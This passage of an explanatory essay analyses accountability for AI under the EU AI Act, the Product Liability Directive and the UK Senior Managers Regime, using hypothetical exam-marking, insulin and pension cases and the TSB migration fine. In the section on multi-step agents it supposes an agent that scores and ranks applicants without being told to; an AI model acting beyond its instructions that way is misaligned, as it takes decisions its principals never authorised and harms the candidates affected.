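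Those rules concern *high-risk* systems. Some are parts of regulated products such as medical devices. The others have uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. Systems with a listed use can be exempt if they do only a narrow or preparatory task, although Cooley, a law firm, notes that their developers must still register them. The Commission's guidance on which systems count as high-risk was still a draft in August, according to Kowalski (2026).

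### An exam-marking program

Suppose the rules are already in force and a private nursing college in Ghent buys a program that marks the essays in its entrance exam. One candidate's essay runs onto a second sheet, but the program reads only the first, and she fails by three points. A lecturer has two working days to check 600 essays, just over a minute and a half for each, and approves the result.

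The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the developer's duties in a marked-up copy of the Act. Article 12 requires the program to automatically log events that help people identify risks and monitor how it works. The article specifies what the log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must identify the people who checked each match. A log for an exam program could therefore show that the lecturer approved a mark without showing whether she opened the essay.

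Article 13 requires instructions that state the program's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances that reduce that accuracy, and the measures for human oversight. If the instructions warn that the program can miss continuation sheets, the college will find it hard to blame the developer. A developer that knew about the problem and left it out of the instructions has broken the rule.

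*Article 26*, reproduced on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, sets out the college's own duties. The college must follow the instructions, monitor the program, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must tell candidates that it is using the program on them. It must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, which could matter if the college's own scanner lost the second sheet. If the college has reason to think the program endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and inform the developer and the authorities.

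If the college controls the logs, it must keep them for at least six months. Six months is short for an exam, because a candidate who discovers the mistake when she reapplies a year later may find that the college has lawfully deleted the evidence.

Some deployers do not realise that the Act gives them duties of their own. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a consultant who helps companies prepare for the Act describes clients who read the developer's duties and assume the vendor will handle oversight and records. This is one consultant's experience, but the misunderstanding is easy to believe, since the college would have bought the program to save work.

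Article 27 probably also requires the college to assess the program's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, explains that this duty covers public authorities and anyone who uses high-risk AI to judge creditworthiness or price insurance. It also covers private organisations that provide public services, and the Act's preamble gives education as an example. The assessment must describe who might be harmed and how, what human oversight there will be, and what the college will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The college must send the results to the regulator. An ordinary private employer that screens job applicants with software has no such duty, although its mistakes can harm people as much as a bank's can.

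### The candidate's right to an explanation

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* lets the candidate ask the college for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the program's role and the main elements of the decision. She can ask only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the program's output, so it still applies when the lecturer approves that output. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, the college could argue that the lecturer had made the decision. AlgoSoc, a research group, expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR's own right to an explanation and applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. That leaves Article 86 with the cases in which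 a human approved the machine's result, which are probably the majority of disputes in schools, banks and personnel departments.

The candidate would see the mistake if the explanation mentioned that the program had marked only one sheet of text. But Article 86 does not set a deadline for the explanation or entitle her to have the essay marked again.

The European consumer organisation BEUC wants guidelines that would make the right more useful. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) recommends that deployers give explanations without waiting for a request, and that those who refuse give their reasons within a short, fixed time. BEUC also wants explanations detailed enough for people to recognise a breach of the Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight, and complain to the regulator under Article 85. This would be a real improvement, because very few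 candidates could otherwise guess how long the lecturer had spent on their essays.

### When the deployer becomes the developer

Suppose the college has its staff mark the essays with a general-purpose chatbot instead of the exam program. Under Article 25, the college would probably become the developer in law, because it would have changed the purpose of an ordinary AI system in a way that makes it high-risk. The same rule applies to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

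Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists some of the duties the college would take on, including formally assessing whether the system meets the Act's requirements, signing a declaration, adding a CE mark and registering the system. A nursing college could hardly fulfil these duties for a chatbot whose training data it has never seen.

The company that built the chatbot must give the college, as the new developer, information and technical help. But Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* describes an exception for companies that have expressly ruled out turning their system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use would therefore leave the college without that help. It is fair to hold the college responsible for a use that it chose, especially if the chatbot's developer had warned against it. But many small deployers will not know that they have become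 developers, and candidates will find out only when they ask for documents that nobody has written.

### What Article 14 expects of the overseer

The lecturer's position depends on Article 14. The developer must design the program so that people can oversee it effectively, and must supply it in a form that enables the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
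- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely.

Each of these is reasonable, but meeting all of them would take a very capable lecturer with plenty of time. Critics object that such rules make overseers responsible for failures they could not have prevented, a problem Elish calls the moral crumple zone. The wording of Article 14 gives the critics some support, because it assigns human oversight particularly to risks that "persist despite" the Act's other requirements. The lecturer therefore has to catch the errors that the developer could not remove through design and testing, which are likely to be the hardest to notice. If she misses one, the log shows that she approved the result, and the college can point to her training certificate.

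The Act does not make the lecturer legally liable for the mistake. Its duties and fines fall on the developer and the college, and Article 9 requires the developer to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible before relying on warnings and training. An overseer can be fined personally only if they are also the deployer, as a self-employed doctor might be. The criticism is much stronger when applied to how the college treats the lecturer, because nothing in Article 14 or Article 26 stops it from disciplining her for the mistake or for overruling the program too often. The Platform Work Directive, by contrast, forbids platforms to punish their overseers for doing their job.

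Article 26 also leaves the college free to organise its own staff and resources, and sets no minimum time for a review. A lecturer who has ninety seconds per essay can best argue that she lacked the "necessary support" the article requires. The Commission has to write guidelines on Article 26, and could help her by treating an impossible workload as a breach by the deployer. For remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires two qualified people to confirm each match separately. A similar rule for failed exams would cost more, but a college could limit it to candidates within a few points of the pass mark.

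Whether trained overseers notice errors as often as Article 14 assumes is a matter for experiments.

### AI agents that take many steps

An exam program produces a mark, which the lecturer can compare with the essay. An AI agent might do the entire job. It could sort the scans, match them with candidates, mark the essays, enter the results in the college's database and email the offers.

Even a reliable agent could make many mistakes this way. If each of the five steps goes right 99.5 per cent of the time for each candidate, and the errors are independent, at least one error will affect about 2.5 per cent of candidates, or about 15 out of 600. A lecturer who sees only the final list cannot tell that the agent attached somebody else's essay to a candidate's name at the second step. If she had to approve every step, she would have 3,000 approvals to make and would soon be clicking without reading.

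The power to stop the system also helps less, because someone has to be watching at the right moment, and stopping an agent after it has sent half of the offers does not withdraw those already sent. It is unclear what a "safe state" would be when 300 candidates have their results and the other 300 do not.

The Act has no separate oversight rule for agents. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, but this affects only which bodies are qualified to assess them. Article 14's general wording is more useful because it requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A regulator could take this to mean that the exam agent must pause before it enters results and again before it sends emails, each time showing the lecturer the essay and the candidate's details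 while she can still prevent harm.

Article 12 could work in a similar way. It does not require a record of every action, but it would be hard to monitor this agent using a log that left out the matching of essays with names.

The developer of a general-purpose agent may never have intended it to mark exams, and a college employee might simply tell it to "deal with the applications". If the agent then scores and ranks the candidates without being told to, it is unclear who changed the system's purpose under Article 25. The most sensible answer is the college, because it gave the agent the job and access to the files. This fits the argument by Baum and colleagues that whoever sets an agent to work must answer for what it does. The college would have a better excuse if it had banned such uses and restricted the agent's access.

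### Who can fine whom

National *market surveillance authorities*, the regulators that check whether products comply with EU rules, will enforce most of these duties. Under Article 99, they can fine a developer or deployer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and since the 2026 amendments for slightly larger ones, the maximum is the lower of the two. If the college counts as such a company and has a turnover of €10 million, it can be fined at most €300,000. Each government decides how far its own public authorities can be fined, so a state university might pay nothing for the same breach.

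The Commission's AI Office regulates an AI system when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Exceptions include law enforcement and financial institutions under their own sector's rules. The AI Office would therefore supervise an exam program that a large model developer built and sold, while a national authority would supervise one that a small company built on another company's model.

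The main list of fines in Article 99 does not cover the rights assessment or the right to an explanation. The AI Office can fine companies for breaching any applicable provision, listed or not, but national authorities depend on the penalties their own country has created for the unlisted ones. A college that ignores a candidate's request for an explanation could therefore face a fine in one country and only a warning in another.

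The candidate can complain to the regulator, but the Act gives her no claim to compensation. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain a developer's or deployer's documents, although under the 2026 amendments they normally have to ask the market surveillance authority for them. Consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions over breaches of the Act since 27 July 2026, according to the legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Students who paid an exam company might count as consumers, but job applicants probably would not.

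### The delay, and what applies now

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Regulation 2026/1744, part of the Commission's Digital Omnibus, moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, the dates moved because technical standards were late and governments were slow to set up their authorities. Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission had wanted the start to depend on whether the standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

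Some delay was reasonable, because companies need to know what a compliant system looks like before they have to build one. The exemption for older systems in Article 111 is harder to defend. If a developer lawfully sells one copy of the exam program before December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. This rewards developers for launching early and then leaving the design largely unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, so candidates at a state university would eventually be protected, but those at the private college might never be.

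The right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, a date also given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The amended timetable postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 12 to 14 and 25 to 27. Article 86 was not postponed because it is in Chapter IX.

Probably no one can use Article 86 yet, because it covers decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk is postponed until December 2027. A candidate could reply that the article refers directly to the list, and that legislators could have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to. Even if she is right and the program counts as high-risk today, it is also a high-risk system that was on the market before December 2027. Under Article 111, the Act applies to the companies that sell or use such systems only after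 a significant redesign.

Read literally, these provisions mean Article 86 currently applies to nothing. A court might avoid this result by limiting the exemption to technical requirements, since the preamble explains the exemption in terms of selling further copies. Neither the Commission nor a court is known to have settled the question.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on certain practices, such as inferring students' emotions in class | 2 February 2025 |
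| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| Deployers' transparency duties, for example about deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, with doubtful effect |
| Logs, instructions, oversight and deployers' duties for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products, except the rights assessment | 2 August 2028 |
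| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Parts of the Act already apply to deployers, but little of it would help the candidate. The transparency duties in force cover emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes and certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). Deployers must also still support their employees' knowledge of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. For now, the candidate's best chance of an explanation is the GDPR, if she can show that the lecturer played no meaningful part in the decision.

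### An injury claim under the Product Liability Directive

People who want compensation have to look outside the AI Act. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products even if they were not careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly includes software. Its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU*.

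The new directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Its original text applied only to products launched after that date, while the old directive continued to cover those launched before it, so neither covered products launched on the day itself. A correction in May 2026 extended the new directive to include them.

Suppose a man in Porto has diabetes and buys a new app in May 2027 that calculates his insulin doses. In September, the developer updates the app's AI model. The next morning the app recommends 14 units, although it had always recommended about four for similar readings. He injects them, faints on the stairs, breaks his hip and cannot work for three months.

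He can claim for the injury and for the wages he lost because of it, and it is much clearer whom he can sue than it was for the baker. The first defendant is the app's developer. If the developer is based outside the EU, he can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. If he cannot identify any of these, he can ask the distributor for a name, and the distributor becomes liable itself if it fails to provide one within a month. If another company's AI model was a defective component of the app, that company can be liable as well, and he can recover the whole amount from either company.

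The claimant must prove that the app was defective, that he was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. Under this test, a manufacturer cannot escape liability simply because its product learned something dangerous by itself, although Matthias thought that a manufacturer could not justly be held responsible for what a machine had learned that way.

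The man does not have access to the update or the test results. To get disclosure under Article 9, he needs enough evidence to make his claim plausible, such as his hospital records and screenshots of both recommendations. The court must then order the developer to disclose its relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also protect trade secrets and require the developer to present the material in an understandable form, rather than as a file of numerical weights, for example.

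The court must presume that the app was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the app broke mandatory safety rules that were meant to prevent this kind of injury;
- an obvious malfunction caused the injury during normal use.

A sudden jump from four units of insulin to 14 could well be an obvious malfunction. If the court finds the app defective, it must also presume that the defect caused the injury, as long as such defects typically cause that kind of injury. Fainting is a typical result of too much insulin.

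His case would be harder if the app had recommended six units instead of four, because that might be a defect or a defensible calculation. If technical complexity still makes a defect, or its causal link with the injury, excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, Article 10(4) requires him to show only that it is likely. The court must then presume it. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. All of these presumptions are rebuttable, so the developer could still win with a log showing that the claimant had typed in the wrong glucose level.

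From August 2028, a breach of the AI Act's rules on logging or oversight might establish that a medical app was defective. Until then, the man has to rely on other safety rules, such as those for medical devices.

The developer could also delete its logs before he sues. He has three years to sue from the time he knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible, but the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months. Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a developer that had already deleted its logs could argue that it had not failed to disclose anything. He should ask the developer to preserve its logs as soon as he leaves hospital. Legislators could have avoided the problem by making developers keep logs for as long as people can sue.

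The developer cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared only after the sale, because it controlled the update. It also cannot rely on a disclaimer in the terms of use. It can argue that the claimant should have noticed the strange recommendation, and a court may reduce his compensation if he was at fault.

The result is different if a nurse follows the app's recommendation and injects the insulin. Under Article 13 of the Product Liability Directive, the developer's liability to the patient does not shrink because the nurse also made a mistake, though the developer may later try to recover part of the money from the nurse's employer. This protects patients from disputes about human oversight better than Article 14 of the AI Act does.

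### Differences between countries

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. As with the Platform Work Directive, people in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot enforce the rules against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and if that fails, the injured person may be able to claim compensation from the state. Both routes are slower and less certain than a claim under a national statute.

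Governments may make the rules stricter or looser only where the directive allows it. The most important exception concerns a defence that manufacturers can normally use, which is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A country that already excluded this defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive, may continue to do so if it notifies the Commission by the same deadline. Other countries may now exclude it for particular categories of product if they can show that this serves the public interest. AI would be a reasonable candidate, because developers will often say that no test could have revealed how a model would behave. To use the defence, a developer must prove that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the problem, not just that its own tests missed it.

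Compensation for pain and distress also depends on national law, so the man with the broken hip could receive quite different sums in Porto and Helsinki.

### Losses the directive does not cover

The directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Psychological harm counts if it is medically recognised. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. According to the preamble, *pure economic loss* (financial loss that does not result from an injury or damaged property), discrimination and invasions of privacy do not by themselves create liability.

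Most of the people in the earlier cases would therefore get nothing. Moffatt overpaid for an airline ticket, the baker did not get a loan, Mobley did not get a job, and the nursing candidate lost a year of her career. If she became clinically depressed, she would have a recognised injury, but she would still have to persuade a court that an unfair exam mark makes a program *unsafe*.

The directive also largely excludes deployers. The college or the bank can be liable under the directive if it developed or substantially modified the system, but not merely because it used the system badly. A patient whose hospital ignored the instructions for a sound diagnostic tool has to sue the hospital under ordinary national law, and usually has to prove fault.

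The directive is harder to apply to chatbots, because it covers software but, according to its preamble, information is not a product. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous mixture of medicines, its developer may argue that information harmed the user, as a mistake in a book might. The user can reply that the software was defective because it generated the mistake. The user's argument seems better, because a chatbot, unlike a book, can produce a new answer for each user, but the courts will have to decide.

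### What the withdrawn directive would have added

The Commission meant to fill some of these gaps with an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which it proposed in September 2022 on the same day as its product liability proposal. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the AI liability proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The proposal would have let a court order the developer or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, even before the injured person had sued. If a defendant in a damages claim refused, the court would have presumed that the defendant had broken its duty of care. In some cases, the court would also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI's output. The defendant could have rebutted both presumptions.

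This could have helped a European baker. Suppose the instructions for the scoring system told banks to check old debts by hand, and her bank had not done so. She could have obtained the instructions and the log. If she proved that the bank had ignored the instructions, the court could have presumed that this led to her low score. She would still have had to prove that the score caused the refusal and that the refusal cost her money. National law would also have had to allow compensation for that kind of loss. German law, for example, generally restricts compensation for purely financial losses outside a contract more than French law does.

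The citizens' groups that objected to the proposal were therefore right that it left claimants with a heavy burden. Companies objected that it would add legal uncertainty to that created by the AI Act and the new product liability rules. This was a reasonable concern about the presumptions, which courts in 27 countries would have had to fit into their own negligence laws, but a much weaker objection to disclosure, since the AI Act will require companies to keep most of the relevant records. The Commission could still propose a short law that gives people in the baker's position access to those records before they decide whether to sue.

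## Banks and insurers: a named senior manager for each area

Fines under the EU's AI Act fall mainly on companies. In British banking and insurance, regulators can also fine the executive who ran the part of the business that went wrong.

### How the regime works

The Senior Managers Regime has applied to British banks since 2016 and to insurers since 2018. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, runs it together with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The PRA supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms, and the FCA supervises how firms treat their customers.

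A firm must put a named person in charge of each key area of its business. It normally needs the regulator's approval before that person starts, and it sends the regulator a *statement of responsibilities* describing the person's role. A public register names the senior managers but does not include their statements. A British baker can therefore look up her bank's senior managers, but she can't find out which of them is responsible for its credit scoring.

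To penalise a senior manager under the main statutory duty, the regulator must prove that the firm broke a rule, that the breach occurred in the manager's area, and that the manager did not take *reasonable steps* to prevent it. Reasonable steps are those that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take at the time. A separate conduct rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to make their area comply with the rules. If the manager did take reasonable steps, only the firm is liable. Penalties for managers range from a public reprimand to a fine or a ban from the industry.

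Parliament created the regime because hardly any senior bankers faced penalties after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that they had avoided penalties by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. A statement of responsibilities makes both excuses harder to use. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) explains that the detailed requirements went into statute because confidence in financial regulation was low at the time.

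The original 2013 act would have gone further by presuming managers were at fault unless they proved otherwise. Parliament dropped this presumption in 2016, before any regulator had used it. The resulting rule combines two of the approaches Bovens described, because the regulator starts at the top of the organisation but judges managers on their own conduct.

### TSB's failed migration

In 2018 TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved from the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. SABIS, the IT business of TSB's new Spanish owner, Sabadell, built the platform with help from other suppliers. TSB made the main move over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. Some of the problems lasted for months.

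Carlos Abarca was TSB's chief information officer. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), his statement of responsibilities put him in charge of the bank's IT and of designing and managing the migration. He and another senior manager shared responsibility for complying with the PRA's outsourcing rules, and his share included the relationship with SABIS.

About two weeks before the move, SABIS sent TSB a letter saying it was confident that the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the letter referred to assurances SABIS had received, or expected to receive, from its own suppliers. The PRA described these assurances as partly "statements of good intention or expectation". Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined them critically. He then told the board in one paragraph that SABIS was ready and that its letter was reliable, but he did not attach the letter.

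He also had earlier warnings, because the few services TSB had already moved to the new platform had each run into problems. He did not make sure the bank formally reassessed whether SABIS could handle the rest. The Bank of England adds that he gave too little thought to whether to investigate further before reassuring the board.

In April 2023, five years after the migration, the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he agreed to settle. It had already fined TSB £18.9 million, reduced from £27 million because the bank also agreed to settle.

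Abarca had played a key part in postponing the migration from November 2017, and the PRA accepted that he and the bank intended to go ahead only when everything was ready. He was still liable, because a manager who relies on a supplier's word without testing it has not taken reasonable steps, however good the manager's intentions.

### Buying AI from a vendor

A bank that buys an AI system depends on its supplier much as TSB depended on SABIS, though nobody blamed AI for TSB's problems. If the vendor says the system is accurate, the responsible manager needs to know which tests the vendor has finished, on what kinds of customer, and with what results. The vendor may also depend on another company's general-purpose model, as SABIS depended on its own suppliers. The PRA did not accept that the right contracts with those suppliers were enough.

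Checks on an AI system also go out of date. The vendor may update the model, or the model may become less accurate as customers and products change (*model drift*). A test before launch is therefore weak evidence of how the system performs nine months later.

The comparison has limits. Abarca was well placed to ask SABIS awkward questions because it belonged to the same group as TSB and he had once run its Spanish arm. A small insurer has much less influence over a large AI developer. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, a submission from an industry body, asks how the regime applies when the supply chain is complex and the technology companies are unregulated.

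A manager who cannot get the vendor's test results can have staff test the system on past cases, limit it to tasks where mistakes are easy to reverse, or refuse to buy it. A manager who did none of these and used the system for important decisions would struggle to defend that choice. British banks therefore have good reason to avoid vendors that keep their test results confidential, as Workday has done with its bias tests.

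### The Mills Review

In July 2026 Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the FCA, published a review commissioned by the FCA's board of how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) sets out a scale of five human roles and assesses how well the regime would work at each level.

| Human role | Division of work | Mills's view of the regime |
|---|---|---|
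| Operator | The human uses AI as a tool | Works well |
| Collaborator | The human and the AI work together | Works well |
| Consultant | The AI recommends and the human decides | Works well, but the human may need to challenge the AI effectively |
| Approver | The AI prepares an action and the human authorises it | Responsibility is clear, but oversight is harder |
| Observer | The AI acts within set limits and the human monitors it | Responsibility is clear, but control is hard to exercise and prove |

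No firm that contributed to the review wanted to change who is accountable. The manager's name stays on the statement of responsibilities whether the software summarises a document or moves a customer's savings. But if the software acts alone and nobody can explain its behaviour, the FCA may struggle to show what the manager should have done differently. Mills fears a gap between what the AI does and the regulator's ability to identify who was in fact responsible, which is close to the responsibility gap that Matthias described. Mills thinks more transparent models and better testing tools might narrow the gap.

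Mills is probably too optimistic about the consultant level. Cigna's doctors, who signed refusals in bulk, were formally at this level. Mills himself warns that oversight weakens when reviewers are overloaded, lack information or trust the model too readily. All three problems can arise well before software is allowed to act alone.

The review recommends that the FCA clarify how senior managers can show they have taken reasonable steps. It also recommends that firms prove their controls work by testing systems before and after launch, detecting when they behave unexpectedly, and showing how staff responded.

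### What guidance has appeared

When the FCA published the review, it promised a guide to good and poor practice later in the year. It published the guide, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October, drawing on its supervision of firms and on the AI systems they have tested with it. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in a summary published by LawFuel, *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), lists governance and accountability among the guide's three main subjects. O’Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (2026) reports that the guide also warns of "overreliance" on AI providers.

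People disagree about whether it tells senior managers enough. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) argues that it does little to clarify what the regulator expects. Six days after his article, the FCA published further expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

The industry has not agreed on what it wants either. Some of TheCityUK's members asked for non-binding worked examples, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem. Examples would be more useful than another general principle, because "reasonable" means little until someone applies it to a particular system.

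### An AI adviser that recommends unsuitable pensions

Suppose a pension firm uses an AI adviser for customers near retirement. After a vendor update, the software starts treating a partner's salary as a guaranteed pension, so it overestimates how much risk some customers can take. Over the next 200 days, 3,000 people who need a steady income put their savings into a volatile fund.

The firm has probably broken the FCA's *suitability* rules, which require personal recommendations to fit the customer's finances and aims. Customers can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whether or not the FCA penalises anyone. The FCA could penalise the head of retirement advice only if it proved that she did not take reasonable steps. The evidence she needs depends on what her staff were supposed to do.

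**Operator.** A human adviser makes the recommendation and uses the software only to summarise the customer's file. The manager needs records showing that she trained advisers to recognise the software's typical mistakes and had someone compare a sample of summaries with the original documents. She should have had the comparison repeated after the update.

When the software acts as a collaborator, it and the adviser draw up the plan together. The firm's records should show which figures came from the software and what the adviser changed. Otherwise, if the plan treats a salary as a pension, nobody can tell later whether the adviser or the software made the mistake.

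**Consultant.** The software recommends a fund, and the adviser accepts or rejects it. As in the baker's case, a log of acceptances proves little by itself. The manager would also need to show how long advisers had for each customer and whether they could see where the income figure came from.

The manager could also test the review by adding some recommendations she knows to be unsuitable. If advisers approved 28 out of 40, she would know the review was not working and could reduce their workload or redesign the screen. If she did nothing, the test result would become the FCA's best evidence against her. That might tempt some managers not to run a test, so the FCA should treat not running one as a failing too.

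As an **approver**, an employee authorises the transfer of the customer's savings after the software prepares it. The manager should be able to show what the employee saw, which cases had to go to a qualified adviser, and how employees could send a case back. Mills expects stronger controls where an action is high-value or hard to reverse. A pension transfer is usually both, so a delay of a few days before the money moves would be a reasonable precaution.

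In the observer role, employees monitor the results while the software advises customers and moves their money. No one approves individual cases, so the evidence has to come from the limits the manager set, the tests she ordered after each update, and the alarms.

Suppose the software advises 100 customers over 60 each day, and before the update it correctly recommended the volatile fund to about 10 of them. That number would usually vary by chance between about 4 and 16. After the update, it jumps to 25. An alarm set at 20 would probably have gone off on the first day, after about 15 unsuitable recommendations. Without an alarm, 15 unsuitable recommendations a day would reach the 3,000 customers in 200 days.

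A rarer fault would not show up in the daily total, so staff would also need to check individual files. If a fault affects 2 per cent of customers, a random monthly sample of 50 files will include no affected customers in more than a third of months, but a sample of 200 will include none in less than one month in fifty. So even at this level, a manager can make choices that a regulator can judge, such as how many files to check and how quickly to stop the software.

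The regime covers only authorised financial firms, so someone who gets the same bad advice from a general-purpose chatbot may have no senior manager to hold responsible and no ombudsman to complain to. According to Mills, about 26 per cent of British consumers trust tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and few realise that the formal routes to redress will not apply. He recommends that the FCA review this within three to six months.

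### The 2026 reforms

The government and the regulators want to halve the administrative burden of the regime and the related rules for less senior staff. Most of the first changes took effect on 24 April 2026. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) lists changes to the requirements for statements of responsibilities, criminal record checks and the *12-week rule*, which lets someone stand in for an absent senior manager without approval. Changes to reporting followed in July, and changes on bullying and similar misconduct in September, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026).

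The second phase of the reforms could matter more for AI. CMS's *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead* notes that it requires amendments to the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. HM Treasury intends to let firms fill some senior posts by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for its approval. Managers in those posts would have the same duties as before. The government would also remove the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities from the Act and let the regulators write their own.

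Many firms complained to HM Treasury that they had to update these statements for minor or temporary changes, such as a new reporting line. It is reasonable to drop such updates. But when a firm hands a task from staff to software, responsibility may in practice move from the head of advice to the head of technology, even if nobody's job title changes. The regulators should make clear that firms must update their statements when this happens.

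### Should one person answer?

Naming a manager in advance spares the regulator much of the search for a responsible person, which Nissenbaum's problem of many hands makes difficult. It also gives the manager, whose own money and career are at risk, a strong reason to ask for test results before the launch. When a bank is fined, its shareholders ultimately pay, and the bank may treat the fine as a cost of doing business. Mills argues that personal accountability could discourage this if firms race to adopt AI.

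The threat of a penalty is weaker if regulators seldom impose one, and they have fined few senior managers. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* reported that the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, and predicted more fines within two years. Investigations often end without a penalty, and no regulator is known to have fined a senior manager over an AI system. This may mean that managers are careful, or that they can easily claim to have taken reasonable steps and regulators struggle to disprove it. Regulators could help outsiders judge by publishing anonymised accounts of investigations they closed because the manager had done enough.

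A named manager could become a scapegoat, or "moral crumple zone", for a system that the whole board wanted. Senior managers are less exposed to this than the baker's loan officer, because they normally have the authority to delay a project or demand more staff, and they are liable only if they did not take reasonable steps. The risk is greater if a firm makes someone responsible for AI without a budget or the power to stop a launch. A regulator that has to approve the appointment can ask about this first, but one that is only notified may not find out until something has gone wrong.

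Fear of blame can also lead managers to collect paperwork instead of making checks. At TSB, the suppliers reassured SABIS, SABIS reassured Abarca, and Abarca reassured the board, so everyone had a document to rely on. The PRA was right to penalise reliance on such a document, because a fine for lacking one would only have encouraged managers to collect more.

**Split responsibility.** Several managers could plausibly answer for the pension firm's AI adviser. The head of advice decided to use it, the head of technology bought it, and the chief risk officer approved the tests. Each could say the fault lay in someone else's area. Some respondents to HM Treasury warned that cutting too many senior posts could leave similar gaps in responsibility or overload the remaining managers.

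The TSB case suggests that managers can split responsibility if the split is precise. Abarca shared responsibility for outsourcing, but the documents made him responsible for the relationship with SABIS, and the PRA fined him for how he handled it. For an AI system, the safest arrangement would be to make one manager responsible for its overall results, give that manager the power to switch it off, and record separately what the other managers must provide. At the pension firm, the head of advice is the natural choice because she is the manager who should know what makes a pension suitable.

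## Government decisions: Robodebt and Canada's directive

British banks answer to outside regulators, but most of the bodies that check a government department are part of the same government. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's oversight bodies failed to stop Robodebt, a scheme that demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing.

The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, which Australians came to call *Robodebt*. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a retired judge, investigated it and reported in July 2023. Her overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The scheme used simple automation, not AI. Its software compared two sets of income records and applied fixed rules to the difference.

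### A false debt from a true income

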